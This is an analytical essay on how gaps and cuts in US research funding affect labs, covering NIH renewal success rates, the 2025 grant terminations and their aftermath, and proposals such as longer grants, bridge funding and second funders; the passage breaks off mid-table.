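In fiscal 2025, 1,475 at-risk investigators won a new R01-type grant, down from 2,075 two years earlier, although about a thousand more had applied. Their success rate was 16.9%, compared with 19.6% for established investigators, who already had money for the following year (NIH). Almost all of the gap arises before the final decision, when reviewers choose which applications to discuss. They discussed at least one application from 60.5% of the at-risk investigators and 69.1% of the established ones. Among investigators whose applications were discussed, 27.9% of the at-risk group and 28.4%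 of the established group won a grant. These two rates have been within two percentage points of each other in every year since 2021.

At-risk investigators seem to have a harder time than established investigators getting reviewers to consider their proposals seriously. One explanation is that a lab without money can't produce the preliminary results that make a proposal convincing. Another is that weaker labs are more likely to run out of money in the first place. Established investigators may also submit more applications each, which would give them more chances to have one discussed.

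A fall in the yearly success rate makes it much harder for investigators who have lost funding to regain it. At the 2023 rate of 27.0%, an investigator who applied every year for three years would have a 61% chance of winning a new grant. At the 2025 rate, the chance would be 43%. These figures assume that the odds stay constant, but they would probably get worse each year, because stronger applicants win grants and leave the pool while the remaining applicants' results get older. The calculation also leaves out renewals.

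In December 2018 a committee of outside advisers recommended that NIH give at-risk investigators with strong applications special consideration for funding. Slides published by the AAMC show what appear to be these investigators' success rates, which were 21% in 2016 and 2017 and 27% in 2018 and 2019. The committee's advice can't have caused the rise, because fiscal 2018 ended before it reported.

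### Resubmitting a rejected proposal

*Downstream funding success of early career researchers for resubmitted versus new applications* (Doyle, Baiocchi and Kiernan, 2021) compared resubmitting a rejected proposal with writing a new one among 11,808 assistant professors at US medical schools. All of them had applied for their first R01 between 2000 and 2014, been refused, and later applied to NIH again. Of those whose proposals reviewers had discussed, 81% resubmitted, compared with 41% of those whose proposals had been rejected without discussion.

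People with better scores were more likely to resubmit, so Doyle and colleagues matched resubmitters with similar people who had submitted a new application instead. They matched on the original score if there was one, the NIH institute's success rate, the applicant's age, degree and publications, and other characteristics. They then compared the two groups' odds of winning any R01. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 67% chance means odds of about 2.

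When reviewers had discussed a rejected proposal, the odds of winning an R01 within three years were 4.2 times as high for investigators who resubmitted as for those who did not. In Doyle and colleagues' model, their chances were about 67%, compared with 33%. For proposals rejected without discussion, the odds were 2.8 times as high, or about 46% compared with 23%. The advantage was smaller after five years but still large, with odds 3.3 times as high for discussed proposals and 2.5 times as high for the others.

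These numbers probably exaggerate the benefit of resubmitting. The comparison group included anyone who sent NIH a new application of any kind, but only an R01 counted as success, so some of the group had moved on to smaller types of grant and weren't competing for an R01. Some applicants may also have resubmitted because an NIH official told them their chances were good, which the data don't record. Doyle and colleagues calculated that an unrecorded factor would have to more than double the odds of resubmitting, and predict success almost perfectly, to account for the whole difference. A weaker factor could still account for part of the difference.

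The bigger problem is that these were all first-time applicants, so the findings may not apply to an established lab. Haggerty and Fenton studied investigators who already had a grant that would run out, and the evidence that resubmitting helps is less clear for them. Resubmissions made up 30% of applications for the typical investigator who won another grant and 33% for one who didn't. Investigators who resubmitted more often had about 1.7 times the odds of winning another grant, but only after adjusting for other characteristics.

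### A lab that closed

Alan Schneyer ran a reproductive endocrinology lab at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, and much of his funding was soft money. Experiments with genetically altered mice had suggested that a protein he was studying for its role in reproduction might also affect how the body handles sugar, and so might matter for diabetes. He applied for a grant to test the idea, but in June 2006 he learned that the application had come back without review. McCook's *Losing your lab* reports that he had to close the lab, and that NIH turned down renewals for more than 4,000 researchers in 2007.

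One of Schneyer's technicians had already decided to go back to school, so the lab had begun to shrink before the refusal. The application was also for a new line of research, so it may not have been a renewal. Still, the case shows that one refusal can close a lab that has no other money for salaries.

Schneyer's experience may not be typical even of hospital scientists. Among the investigators Haggerty and Fenton studied, 68% of those at independent hospitals won another large NIH grant, a higher share than at medical schools or other universities.

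### Whether the refusal caused the exit

The timing of the exits is the best reason to think that losing a grant drives people out. The steepest losses came as the first grants ended, whereas departures caused mainly by age or changing interests should be spread more evenly. However, people who had already decided to leave would also naturally do so when a grant ended. At-risk applicants have a median age of 56, so some of those who disappear from the records would soon have retired anyway.

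Comparing applicants just above and just below the funding line can separate these explanations, but so far this has been done only for people early in their careers, such as the first-time NIH applicants whom Wang and colleagues studied. Haggerty and Fenton had scores for most of the later applications from their 1,496 investigators, but used them to predict who would win another grant, not to compare narrowly successful renewals with narrowly unsuccessful ones. Their data show that investigators with weaker applications were more likely to drop out, which would be true even if the refusals themselves had no effect.

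No one seems to have counted investigators' papers before and after a failed renewal. The closest estimate is Jacob and Lefgren's finding that a grant leads to about one extra paper in five years, but it covers all R01 applications, not just renewals. A simple count would be hard to interpret, because labs that have just had a few bad years are more likely to be refused.

Suppose a lab normally publishes ten papers in five years, but a failed experiment cuts this to six and its renewal is refused. With its usual funding, it would have returned to ten over the next five years. Without the grant, it publishes eight. Comparing the two periods would show output rising by two papers, although the refusal reduced it by two. A fair test would compare the lab with others whose output had fallen just as far but whose grants were renewed.

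## Abrupt cuts across a whole funding system

When one lab loses a renewal, the investigator can apply to other funders and the staff can look for jobs in other labs nearby. A cut that hits many labs at once removes some of those alternatives. A study of temporary cuts to particular fields between 2001 and 2017 found that they led to fewer papers, fewer start-ups and more patents. In 2025 the US government cut research grants much more widely. Most of the evidence on what followed comes from surveys, because papers and tax records take years to show an effect.

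### How a shared cut differs from a single refusal

Researchers who narrowly missed NIH grants could probably rely on other funders and on colleagues who still had funding, whereas Soviet scientists after 1991 had almost no such help. When a cut affects a whole funding system, labs are closer to the Soviet situation, because the colleagues they would turn to lose money too.

Laid-off staff also have a harder time finding new jobs when many labs close at once. Suppose a country has 1,000 labs with eight staff each, and every lab hires one new person a year. If 10 labs close, 80 people look for work and the other labs have 990 openings. If 300 labs close, 2,400 people compete for 700 openings, along with that year's new graduates. The remaining labs would probably also hire less, because their investigators would worry about their own next renewal.

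System-wide cuts are also harder to study. Difference-in-differences needs a comparison group that the cut didn't affect, but displaced scientists may win grants or take jobs that would otherwise have gone to people in that group. Both groups then do worse, and the gap between them understates the total loss.

### Temporary cuts to single fields

Babina, He and colleagues (2023), in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, studied what happened when federal money for a narrow field suddenly fell. They used the accounts of 22 universities from 2001 to 2017 to identify everyone paid from a research grant, then linked those people to tax records, patents and biomedical papers. The government gives each of its funding programs a code, and they treated each code, such as the one for research on cardiovascular diseases, as a field.

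They looked for fields whose federal funding fell by at least 40% in one year and later returned to its earlier level, leaving out fields that had had a large change in the previous two years. They compared the remaining 61 fields with 210 that had never had a cut that large. They assigned researchers to a field if it had supplied more than half of their funding before the cut, which gave them 1,300 affected and 16,700 unaffected researchers.

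Babina and colleagues needed the cuts to be temporary because a field that is running out of ideas might lose both its money and its papers, which would make the cut look more harmful than it was. A field whose money soon returns probably wasn't in decline. They say that agencies often trimmed programs because of unexpected shortfalls, some of which Congress caused by earmarking money for unrelated projects. Before the cuts, the two groups of researchers had similar funding, papers and patents.

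Funding for the affected fields roughly halved and recovered in less than three years. The average affected researcher's federal spending fell by 28% and stayed lower after the field's funding had recovered. Researchers who had not won a grant recently accounted for all of the effects. A lab with three years left on its grant could wait for the money to return, but a lab whose grant was ending had to compete for about half as much money.

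Private money replaced part of the loss. In fields that receive any private funding, researchers' private money rose by 29%, and their total funding fell by 14%. The cuts also changed what they produced:

| Outcome, per researcher per year | Sample average | Change after a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.30 | −15% |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | 0.23% | Roughly doubled |
| Chance of working at a brand-new high-tech company | 0.23% | −80% |
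| Chance of working at a university | 50% | −30% |

The 95% confidence interval for the fall in papers runs from about 4% to 27%. The effect seems to start in the second or third year after the cut, though the yearly estimates are noisy. The decline comes entirely from faculty, who published 18% fewer papers. Basic research papers fell by 26%, while applied papers barely changed. Babina and colleagues conclude that the cuts mostly removed papers that would have been highly cited. Highly cited papers fell by 19% and less-cited papers by 12%, but the margins of error overlap widely, so the evidence for this is only suggestive.

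The start-up result is based on very few companies. At the average rate, 1,300 researchers would produce about three high-tech start-up jobs a year, so an 80% fall means two or three fewer. The confidence interval includes a fall of only 13%. Babina and colleagues count as an entrepreneur anyone who works at a high-tech company in its first year, so the figure includes early employees as well as founders.

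Most of the extra patents were seldom cited by later patents. Babina and colleagues think private funding explains them. Federal agencies usually claim no rights to the results of the research they fund, whereas companies' contracts give them broad rights. More than 40% of the company-owned patents in the data belonged to a company that had funded the research, compared with 1.6% expected by chance. So a researcher who replaces a federal grant with company money may do as much work as before but publish less of it.

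The cuts had no clear effect on wages, whereas staff from the delayed labs that Tham and colleagues studied later earned less. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies compare different groups. Both use the same kind of university payroll data, and some of the same economists worked on both.

These margins of error may be too narrow. The main estimates allow for the same person appearing in several years, but everyone in a field experienced the same cut, so the study has 61 independent events rather than 1,300. The cuts also happened at different times and in different fields, and researchers could turn to other agencies whose budgets were intact, so a cut across the whole system should do more harm per dollar withdrawn.

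### The terminations of 2025

After President Trump took office in January 2025, his executive orders led federal agencies to review existing grants and cancel some of them. Agencies also cut off money to particular universities. Agarwal describes these changes in *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future*, written for the Association of American Universities, which represents major research universities. By January 2026, the National Science Foundation had reportedly canceled or suspended 1,996 grants, according to *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026).

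*How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of the NIH cuts, using a list from Grant Witness, a public tracker of canceled grants. NIH terminated 2,291 grants between February 28 and August 22, 2025, and froze another 1,534. The terminated grants were worth $5.08 billion, of which labs had already spent nearly 52%. NIH withdrew the remaining $2.45 billion.

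That is about 7% of what NIH awards in a year. A lab usually spends the early part of a grant hiring people and collecting data, so cancellation halfway through can waste much of that work. Oliveira and colleagues credit the terminated grants with more than 14,000 papers, so many of these projects had been productive.

Oliveira and colleagues stress that the terminations affected every region and type of institution, but the losses were very concentrated. Harvard had 637 of the terminated grants and the University of California system had 485, which together made up almost half. These two lost about $1.8 billion, or 73% of all the money withdrawn, calculated by multiplying each institution's total by the share canceled. The administration said it was withholding Harvard's money over the university's handling of antisemitism on campus, so losing a grant there was weak evidence of the project's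 quality.

The cuts also affected labs whose own grants survived. Rohner and colleagues found 53 universities that announced hiring freezes, layoffs or smaller doctoral intakes between January and September 2025 and blamed federal cuts for them. A postdoc who lost a job at one university would therefore have found fewer openings at others.

The fall in new NIH awards that year may have affected a larger number of established labs than the terminations did. NIH made roughly 1,500 fewer R01-type awards in fiscal 2025 than in the previous year, while Oliveira and colleagues count 928 terminated R01s. The two losses aren't equivalent, because part of the fall came from NIH paying more grants in full at the start, and a refused applicant may not have been relying on the money.

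### Who held the terminated grants

Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the terminations disproportionately affected early-career researchers and women. Their data give the rank of each grant holder, and the amounts below come from multiplying each group's total funding by the share canceled:

| Rank of grant holder | Grants terminated | Share held by women | Money canceled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 1,044 | 38% | $1.72 billion |
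| Associate professor | 366 | 49% | $299 million |
| Assistant professor | 251 | 60% | $94 million |
| Postdoc | 100 | 48% | $7 million |
| Doctoral student | 279 | 60% | $6 million |
| Others | 251 | 46% | $333 million |

Assistant professors, postdocs and doctoral students held 27% of the terminated grants but about 4% of the canceled money. Women held 46% of the terminated grants. The study doesn't report either group's share of all NIH grants, so its figures don't show whether the terminations affected either group disproportionately. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that a full comparison would need NIH's whole portfolio.

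The study's tables show that NIH canceled 42.1% of women's funding and 51.8% of men's, so women lost a smaller share of their grants. The text also reverses this result, giving 57.9% for women and 48.2% for men as the shares still unspent when NIH canceled the grants. Those are the shares already spent. Women also lost less money, with a median of $250,000 compared with $438,000 for men, mainly because their grants were smaller.

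Early-career researchers probably still suffered more than the table suggests. A canceled fellowship is a small sum, but it may be a doctoral student's whole income. NIH also terminated 101 institutional training grants, each of which can support a group of trainees, and withdrew two thirds of their money. The table counts only grant holders, but a professor's R01 also pays postdocs, students and technicians, whose jobs are less secure than the professor's.

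### Restored money and slow awards in 2026

NIH withdrew $2.45 billion, but the final loss is smaller because courts blocked some of the cuts and Congress restored much of the funding early in 2026. Congress rejected the president's proposal to cut NIH's budget by about 40% and appropriated $48.7 billion for the year, according to Partnership to End Addiction, a nonprofit that follows health policy.

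WUSF's *After NIH grant cuts, breast cancer research at Harvard slowed* (2026) shows that a lab can be harmed even when its funding is restored. Joan Brugge, who studies the origins of breast cancer at Harvard, was six years into a seven-year, $7 million grant when the government froze it in April 2025. She told staff she couldn't guarantee their salaries, and some lab members lost their own federal fellowships. Seven of her 18 employees left.

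The money resumed in September after a freeze of about five months, which had led to the loss of more than a third of Brugge's staff. Meanwhile, the government had barred Harvard researchers from applying for new grants. A judge lifted the ban, but by then Brugge had missed the deadline for her renewal, so her funding was due to end in August 2026. Foundations and donors gave her enough to refill two positions for at least a year, but applicants were wary.

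By May 2026, Sean Eddy, a computational biologist at Harvard, had given up hope of getting his grant back. Texas Public Radio's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) reports that he had let go almost all of his staff of more than a dozen. His group's software for comparing DNA and protein sequences is used around the world. Eddy, who is 60, estimated that the loss had set him back a decade. He wanted a younger scientist to take over the lab, but Harvard had frozen hiring.

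Labs looking for new grants in 2026 also had to wait because the White House budget office was slow to let NIH spend the money Congress had approved. Berg, who counts NIH's awards, found about 2,300 new grants at one point early in the year, roughly half as many as at the same point in 2025, according to Michigan Public's version of the story. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *For U.S. medical researchers, shrinking labs and bare budgets* (2026) reported that competitive NIH grants had fallen by more than half.

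The AAMC's count fell by only about a quarter in two years, probably because it includes yearly payments on existing grants. NIH also has fewer people to process awards. Its workforce has fallen to about 17,100, the lowest in at least two decades, according to KFF Health News' *The NIH Workforce Is Its Smallest in Decades*.

In late September 2026, *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (Kim, 2026) still reported experts' view that a stable total budget was hiding deeper disruption. The fiscal year ended on September 30, and NIH's final figures, which will show whether awards caught up by then, are probably months away. Even if awards did catch up, labs that waited until the summer will have had the kind of funding gap that Tham studied.

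### What young scientists said they would do

Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, happened to be studying the management of biomedical labs when the cuts began. In March 2025 they sent a short survey to more than 13,000 doctoral students and postdocs, and 916 people from 770 labs replied, about 7%. Respondents gave their plans at that moment and what they remembered thinking six months earlier:

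| | Six months earlier, as remembered | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to stay in academia | 66% | 44% |
| Likely to stay in the United States | 93% | 72% |
| Satisfied or neutral about having done a PhD | 92% | 76% |

These are large changes for half a year. Agarwal reports that plans to stay in the country fell more among foreign researchers, and most among Europeans. NIH's terminations had only just begun in March 2025, so most respondents can't have been reacting to the loss of their own grant. Their answers seem to reflect worries about future funding, immigration rules and visas.

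People who are unhappy now may remember having been happier than they were. Azoulay and colleagues could check for this because about a quarter of the respondents had answered a question about satisfaction with their PhD before the end of 2024. Their earlier answers matched what they remembered, according to Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026). But the check covers only satisfaction, so it doesn't show whether people accurately remembered their plans to stay in academia or the country.

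The low response rate is a bigger problem, because anxious people have more reason to answer a survey about their future. If none of the people who didn't reply had changed their plans, the share likely to stay in academia would have fallen by about 1.5 percentage points instead of 22. That assumption is extreme, and the real fall is probably well above 1.5 points, but the survey data aren't enough to estimate it.

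Survey answers about intentions also depend heavily on the question. In the same month, the journal Nature polled its readers, and 803 of the 1,030 American postdocs and doctoral students who answered (78%) were considering a move abroad, according to Scientific American. In the other survey, 72% of the young scientists said they were likely to stay. Nature's readers chose whether to take part, and someone can consider leaving while still expecting to stay.

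Sadun told the Harvard Gazette that people don't always act on their stated intentions. Records of where graduates go would be a better test. The American Institute of Physics tracks how many physics degree recipients leave the United States, but its series runs only to the class of 2024–25, too early to show much of the response.

### What grant holders and records show

STAT, a health news site, surveyed nearly 1,000 established investigators with NIH funding about what they had already done, which is more reliable than asking about plans. More than a quarter had laid off lab members, and more than two in five had canceled planned research, according to Partnership to End Addiction. Healthcare Brew's *A year into funding cuts, where do NIH researchers stand?* (2026) reports that among those whose grants NIH had cut or delayed, 35% said they had recovered all of their money by the end of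 2025, 26% had recovered some and 27% had recovered none.

The Boston Globe (2026) and a polling firm contacted nearly 4,000 NIH-funded scientists in Massachusetts, and 367 (about 9%) replied. A third had laid off workers, and most had delayed hiring. More than one in six said they had lost researchers to institutions in other countries. These figures probably overstate the damage nationwide, because Harvard accounted for much of the canceled money and scientists with canceled grants were more likely to reply.

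The American Society of Naturalists sent its *2026 July Survey* (2026) to tens of thousands of ecologists, evolutionary biologists and marine scientists, whose fields depend less on NIH. Almost 1,000 replied. For the second year running, respondents reported losing jobs and training places because of cuts or the threat of them. Because the response rate was so low, the survey is better evidence of the kinds of harm than of how common they are.

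All three surveys found that many labs laid people off, but none reports how many of those people found other research jobs. A technician laid off by one lab and hired by another counts as a loss in these data, although science as a whole may have lost nothing. Tham and colleagues were able to follow such people through tax records, but no equivalent study of the 2025 cuts exists yet.

Administrative records, unlike surveys, don't depend on who chooses to reply. Researchers at Yale used NIH's public database to count NIH-funded scientists, and CIDRAP's *In 2025, the number of NIH-backed PIs and fellows declined* reports that the total fell in 2025, most steeply among Black researchers. The counts show who held NIH funding but not who left science.

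Doctoral admissions at major research universities also fell by 15%, which Agarwal attributes to uncertainty about federal funding. The United States issued a third fewer visas to international students in 2025, which may explain part of the fall. Unlike laid-off staff, students who are not admitted never enter a lab, so studies of existing staff will miss them.

### Economists' output at exposed universities

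Economists usually circulate drafts before peer review, so their field provides an early test of how funding cuts affect papers. Rohner and colleagues collected 28,081 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. They compared papers from US universities that get an above-average share of their research money from the federal government with papers from less dependent US universities and from British universities.

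Output did not fall more at universities that depended more on federal funding. US economists as a whole produced fewer papers relative to British ones after 2025, but the estimate is too imprecise to support much of a conclusion. These results are weak evidence about labs, because only 18% of the US papers acknowledged any federal funding, and economics receives almost none of the federal research money at the typical university. Economists can keep writing when a grant ends, whereas a biology lab without money may be unable to pay anyone to run experiments.

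Their main finding is that economists at the more dependent universities made less use of words that federal agencies were flagging in grant applications. The press published a list of these words in early 2025, including "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis". The share of papers using such words about gender, race or the environment fell by about 2.5 percentage points relative to less dependent universities. This is a fall of roughly a quarter, since about 11% of all the papers in the sample used them that way. Half of it came from papers whose main question was about one of those subjects, so economists seem to have done more than change their wording.

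The fall also appeared in papers that didn't acknowledge federal funding, which is why Rohner and colleagues think self-censorship explains it better than lost grants. The result is borderline, though, with a p-value of 0.052 in one version of the analysis and 0.025 in another. When they classified authors by their pre-2025 university, the fall was only 1.2 points and could have been due to chance. If the finding holds up, a threat to funding can change the direction of research even among people with little grant money to lose, much as the earlier cuts pushed university researchers towards patents.

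### When effects on papers could appear

The terminations happened 13 to 19 months ago, and most biomedical papers published since then report work that labs did beforehand. In Babina and colleagues' data, publications began to fall in the second or third year after a cut, close to the lag Sattari and colleagues found for new funding. If the 2025 cuts follow the same pattern, their effect on papers should become visible in 2027 or 2028, so we could learn very little from a study that finds no fall in 2026.

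Employment effects take longer to measure, even though they appear sooner. Tham and colleagues published their results in 2024, using grants renewed no later than 2018. A similar study of the 2025 terminations could take until the early 2030s, although universities' payroll data might show some of the effects earlier.

The cuts will also be hard to study because most of the canceled money was at two institutions, Harvard and the University of California. Comparing terminated grants with surviving ones across the country would largely compare those two with everywhere else. Harvard researchers also faced a hiring freeze and, for a time, a ban on applying for new grants, so the effects of these would be mixed with those of the terminations. Comparing labs within the same university would avoid some of these problems, but the government froze nearly everyone's money at Harvard, leaving few unaffected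 labs there.

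## Longer grants, bridge funding and second funders

A funder that wants to prevent gaps can make its grants last longer, offer bridge money between them, or let labs hold more than one grant. Economists have tested long grants against a comparison group, but only in an elite private program that also paid more and chose its scientists carefully. Nobody seems to have measured whether bridge money keeps people in research, so the case for it rests on the harm that gaps do. All these remedies use money that could have gone to another lab.

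### Howard Hughes investigators

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private US foundation, appoints biomedical scientists and lets them decide what to work on. In the 1990s an appointment lasted five years, and the first review was lenient towards people whose early experiments had failed. Investigators who lost their appointment received two more years of money while they looked for other funding. An NIH renewal, by contrast, depends heavily on what the lab produced during the last grant.

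Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with about 400 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose records made them look like plausible HHMI appointees, and used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups' papers changed after the appointment date.

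HHMI investigators published about 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also changed research direction more often and had about 35% more "flops", papers cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues interpret the flops as a sign that appointees took more risks, because scientists who were simply improving should have had fewer. But the number of flops grew by about as much as the number of papers, so an appointee's typical paper was no more likely to flop, which weakens this evidence. The near doubling of top papers is harder to explain by volume alone.

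The cause of the gains is also unclear. HHMI tries to pick scientists who are about to do exceptional work, and its reviewers can consider things a publication record doesn't show, such as exciting unpublished results. If they are good at this, the appointees would have pulled ahead anyway, and neither the weighting nor difference-in-differences would correct for it. The appointments were also larger than NIH grants and had fewer conditions. Appointees could still hold NIH grants, so they gained a second funder as well as more time.

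The study is therefore decent evidence that the whole package helps outstanding scientists, but it can't show what would happen if NIH only added two years to an ordinary lab's R01.

### What professors would trade for a longer grant

Natural experiments that vary only a grant's length are hard to find, because longer grants usually bring more money. Of about 222,000 grants to large US universities between 2000 and 2012, fewer than 1.5% lasted more than six years and paid less than $1 million. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) therefore asked 4,175 American professors about hypothetical grants.

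In one experiment, each professor compared a shorter grant of two to five years with a longer one of six to ten. The survey gave the size of the shorter grant, and the professor said how large the longer one would need to be to be equally attractive. On average, the shorter grant offered $782,000 over 3.5 years, and professors wanted $607,000 to accept eight years instead.

Myers and Tham summarize the answers with a single number, γ (gamma), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for people who care more about money than time. A professor is indifferent between a grant of $A_1$ dollars over $D_1$ years and one of $A_2$ dollars over $D_2$ years when

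$$A_2 = A_1 \left(\frac{D_1}{D_2}\right)^{(1-\gamma)/\gamma}$$

Myers and Tham estimate γ at about 0.77, which means that the average professor would give up $57,000 of a $782,000 grant to have 4.5 years instead of 3.5. The figure falls to $34,000 without the tenth of respondents most willing to trade money for time. They conclude that money matters much more to researchers than time.

The survey behind that conclusion told professors that they would receive all the money at once and lose whatever they hadn't spent by the end, so an extra year only postponed the deadline. The conclusion therefore doesn't show that researchers don't value stability. By the formula, a professor with $2 million over five years would accept about $1.8 million over seven. The lab's budget would fall from $400,000 a year to $258,000, and it would probably have to let people go. Guaranteeing $400,000 a year for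 all seven years would cost the funder $2.8 million, and the professor would much prefer it.

The survey also covered only professors, 59% of whom had tenure. It left out postdocs and graduate students, who are the most likely to lose US work after a delayed renewal, so the amount professors would pay for an extra year probably understates its value to the whole lab.

Myers and Tham sorted professors by how much they should value longer grants, based on age, appetite for risk, dependence on grants for salary, research costs and ability to raise more money. The fifth who should care most would give up $71,000 for an extra year, compared with $44,000 for the fifth who should care least. Longer but smaller NIH grants would therefore probably attract cautious scientists who find it hard to raise money elsewhere. These scientists may also be the ones a lapse would hurt most.

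### Whether longer grants encourage risk

In their other experiment, Myers and Tham offered each professor one imaginary grant of random size and length and asked which two of five changes it would lead to. Just over half included riskier projects in their two. Longer grants did not affect this choice on average, but they made tenured professors more willing to take risks. Doubling a grant's length raised the share choosing riskier projects by about 7 percentage points more among tenured professors than among untenured ones. Untenured professors may face a tenure decision before a longer grant would make a difference to them.

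Longer grants also made professors of all ranks less likely to say they would work faster. But changing a grant's size or length by 15 to 30%, about as much as a funder realistically might, would change the share of professors choosing any one strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

These answers concern hypothetical money, and respondents lost nothing by answering carelessly. Only 3.3% of the professors who received the survey completed it. To address this, Myers and Tham randomly varied the rewards and reminders they sent, which raised the response rate from 1.9% to about 4.5%. They used this variation to correct the trade-off estimates for differences between people who replied and people who didn't, and the estimates changed little. Respondents' reported salaries roughly matched public records, which makes careless answers less likely but doesn't show that a scientist with a longer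 grant would behave as predicted.

NIH tried something similar with actual grants in 2015, when NIGMS introduced the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA), which supports a scientist's whole research program instead of one project. Myers and Tham estimate that a MIRA lasts about 30% longer than traditional funding but pays 10 to 20% less in total. Some scientists welcomed the stability, while others feared they would have to lay people off. Myers and Tham could not formally evaluate the awards because the rollout was too complicated.

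Even if longer grants don't change how scientists work, they should make lapses less frequent, because labs would renew less often. About a fifth of successful R01 renewals involve a lapse. If every lab renewed every four years, about 5% would have a lapse in any given year. If terms were 30% longer, that would fall to about 4%, but the remaining lapses would be no shorter. NIH (2026) announced in October that it would make wider use of investigator-focused awards, which include MIRA.

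### Bridge funding

NIH's own bridge scheme is the R56, which typically pays for a year or two of work on an R01 proposal that just missed the funding line. Investigators can't apply for one, because NIH staff choose from rejected R01 applications, including renewals. The lab is supposed to use the time to gather results for another attempt.

No published study seems to have compared R56 holders with similar investigators who did not get the award, to see whether the holders kept more of their staff or won more grants. A simple comparison would not show whether the award helped, because NIH staff presumably pick the near misses they consider most promising. NIH could measure the effect by awarding R56s by lottery among the near misses it is willing to support. A funder that offers bridge funding down to a fixed score could also compare applicants just above and below that score.

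Investigators considered university bridge funds too small to save jobs, and the funds are also least reliable when many labs need them at once. Universities use NIH's past award patterns to estimate how many labs they will have to support between grants. According to AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), NIH made awards so late in fiscal 2025 and 2026 that universities didn't know until near the end of each year which grants would come through. A university in that position has to support more labs for longer while losing the overhead payments that the missing grants would have brought.

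The nearest thing to evidence that bridge grants work comes from Canada. Traag and colleagues suggest that bridge grants may be why early winners had no clear advantage at the Canadian Institutes of Health Research. This is plausible but untested, because they didn't compare near misses who received a bridge grant with those who did not. Bridge grants would also help explain why near misses there caught up with narrow winners, but not why the near misses ended up slightly ahead.

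### A six-month bridge for single-grant labs

The most specific proposal is in *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding*, a Good Science Project newsletter article about Tham and colleagues' findings. It suggests that NIH consider giving investigators with a single R01 up to six months of bridge money after the grant expires, and deducting it from any renewal.

Six months of bridge funding would cover most delays, since half of the lapses longer than 30 days last less than about three months. It would cost NIH little when the renewal succeeds, because NIH would only be paying part of the next grant early. But the lab would then have six months less money at the end of its next term, and if its renewal came late again, it would need another bridge to avoid an equally damaging lapse.

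The cost is higher when renewals fail. The median single-R01 lab in Tham's data spent $17,100 a month, so six months of funding would cost about $103,000 before overhead. If NIH gave this amount to 100 labs and 35 won their renewals, the rate at the National Cancer Institute in 2024, the other 65 would not repay it. NIH would lose about $6.7 million. The loss would be smaller in practice, because some of those labs would succeed with a resubmission and repay the money later. The money would also give staff time to find other jobs.

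NIH could limit the cost by offering the bridge only to labs whose renewals had already scored well enough, but that might come too late to keep staff. The harm from short lapses suggests that people leave because they are uncertain about the money. If so, a lab would need to know about the bridge before its staff started looking for work. An automatic bridge would achieve this, but NIH would then also have to pay for labs that don't win renewal.

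The case for bridge funding is inferred from Tham and colleagues' finding that labs with a funding gap lose people. Filling the gap should therefore help, but a bridge grant with no promise of renewal may not reassure a postdoc who is deciding whether to leave.

### Second grants and second funders

A second R01 largely protects a lab's staff from a delay, but investigators spend a lot of time trying to get one. A researcher at a top university told the Good Science Project that they spent nearly all of one year writing ten R01 proposals and won none, then won three in a row the next year with resubmissions.

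Second grants also leave less money for labs that have none. Suppose NIH can fund 200 R01s. It could give one each to 200 labs with eight staff, or two each to 100 labs with 16, roughly the sizes in Tham and colleagues' data. Both arrangements employ 1,600 people. If a fifth of the single-grant labs have a delayed renewal, 320 people are affected, and about ten of them (3%) end up without US work as a result. Concentrating the grants would spare those ten people but leave 100 labs without an R01.

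This comparison counts only delays, so it understates the value of a second grant. A refused renewal can close a lab that has no other money, and refusals are more common than delays. Still, the comparison shows why a funder might reasonably prefer supporting more labs to making each one safer. In August 2026 NIH published *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap*, its response to comments on a plan to limit how many research project grants an investigator can hold at once. How much protection labs would lose depends on the limit, since a cap of three would still allow a second grant as insurance but a cap of one would not.

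A second grant protects against more kinds of loss if it comes from a different funder. When the government froze Harvard's grants in 2025, a second R01 would have been frozen with the first, while foundation money let Joan Brugge refill two positions. The other evidence is indirect. In the survey by Myers and Tham, professors who could raise money more easily put less value on a longer grant, as one would expect if money from other funders can substitute for more time. Nobody seems to have compared how labs with two funders and labs with two grants from one funder get through a lapse.

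### The cost of a long commitment

Funders have good reasons to keep grants short. Scientists often learn only after a year or two that a project won't work, and a funder that has promised seven years of money can't easily give the rest to someone with a better idea. Short grants let it look at early results before deciding whether to continue.

NIH rarely stops funding a grant partway through its term, and has nearly always paid the next yearly installment. It mainly decides whether to keep funding a project at the competing renewal, so lengthening the term would give up more control than paying for the current term in advance. That loss of control matters more if reviewers are good at telling which labs have run out of ideas.

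Longer grants also mean fewer openings each year. An agency that can support 16 labs at a time makes four awards a year if grants last four years, but only about 2.3 a year if they last seven. Outsiders have to wait longer for a chance to replace a funded lab, which favors whoever holds the grants when the policy begins.

### Paying for the whole grant at the start

NIH has recently begun paying some grants in full at the start, which makes funding more secure for the labs that receive them but can leave other labs without funding. R&D World's *What the NIH's new funding model means for your lab* lists as advantages that NIH would no longer begin each year with most of its budget promised to existing projects, and that a lab could keep working through a government shutdown.

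Paying for a four-year grant in full in the first year uses money that could have covered the first year of four such grants. Act for NIH (2026), an advocacy group, gives an example in which each grant is worth $2 million.

What happens afterwards is less obvious. Suppose an agency has $8 million a year and supports 16 labs with four-year grants of this size. Each year four grants end and four begin. If it switches to paying all new grants in full, it still owes installments on the old ones:

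| Year after the switch | Old grants still to pay | New grants | Labs with a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12 | 4 | 16 |
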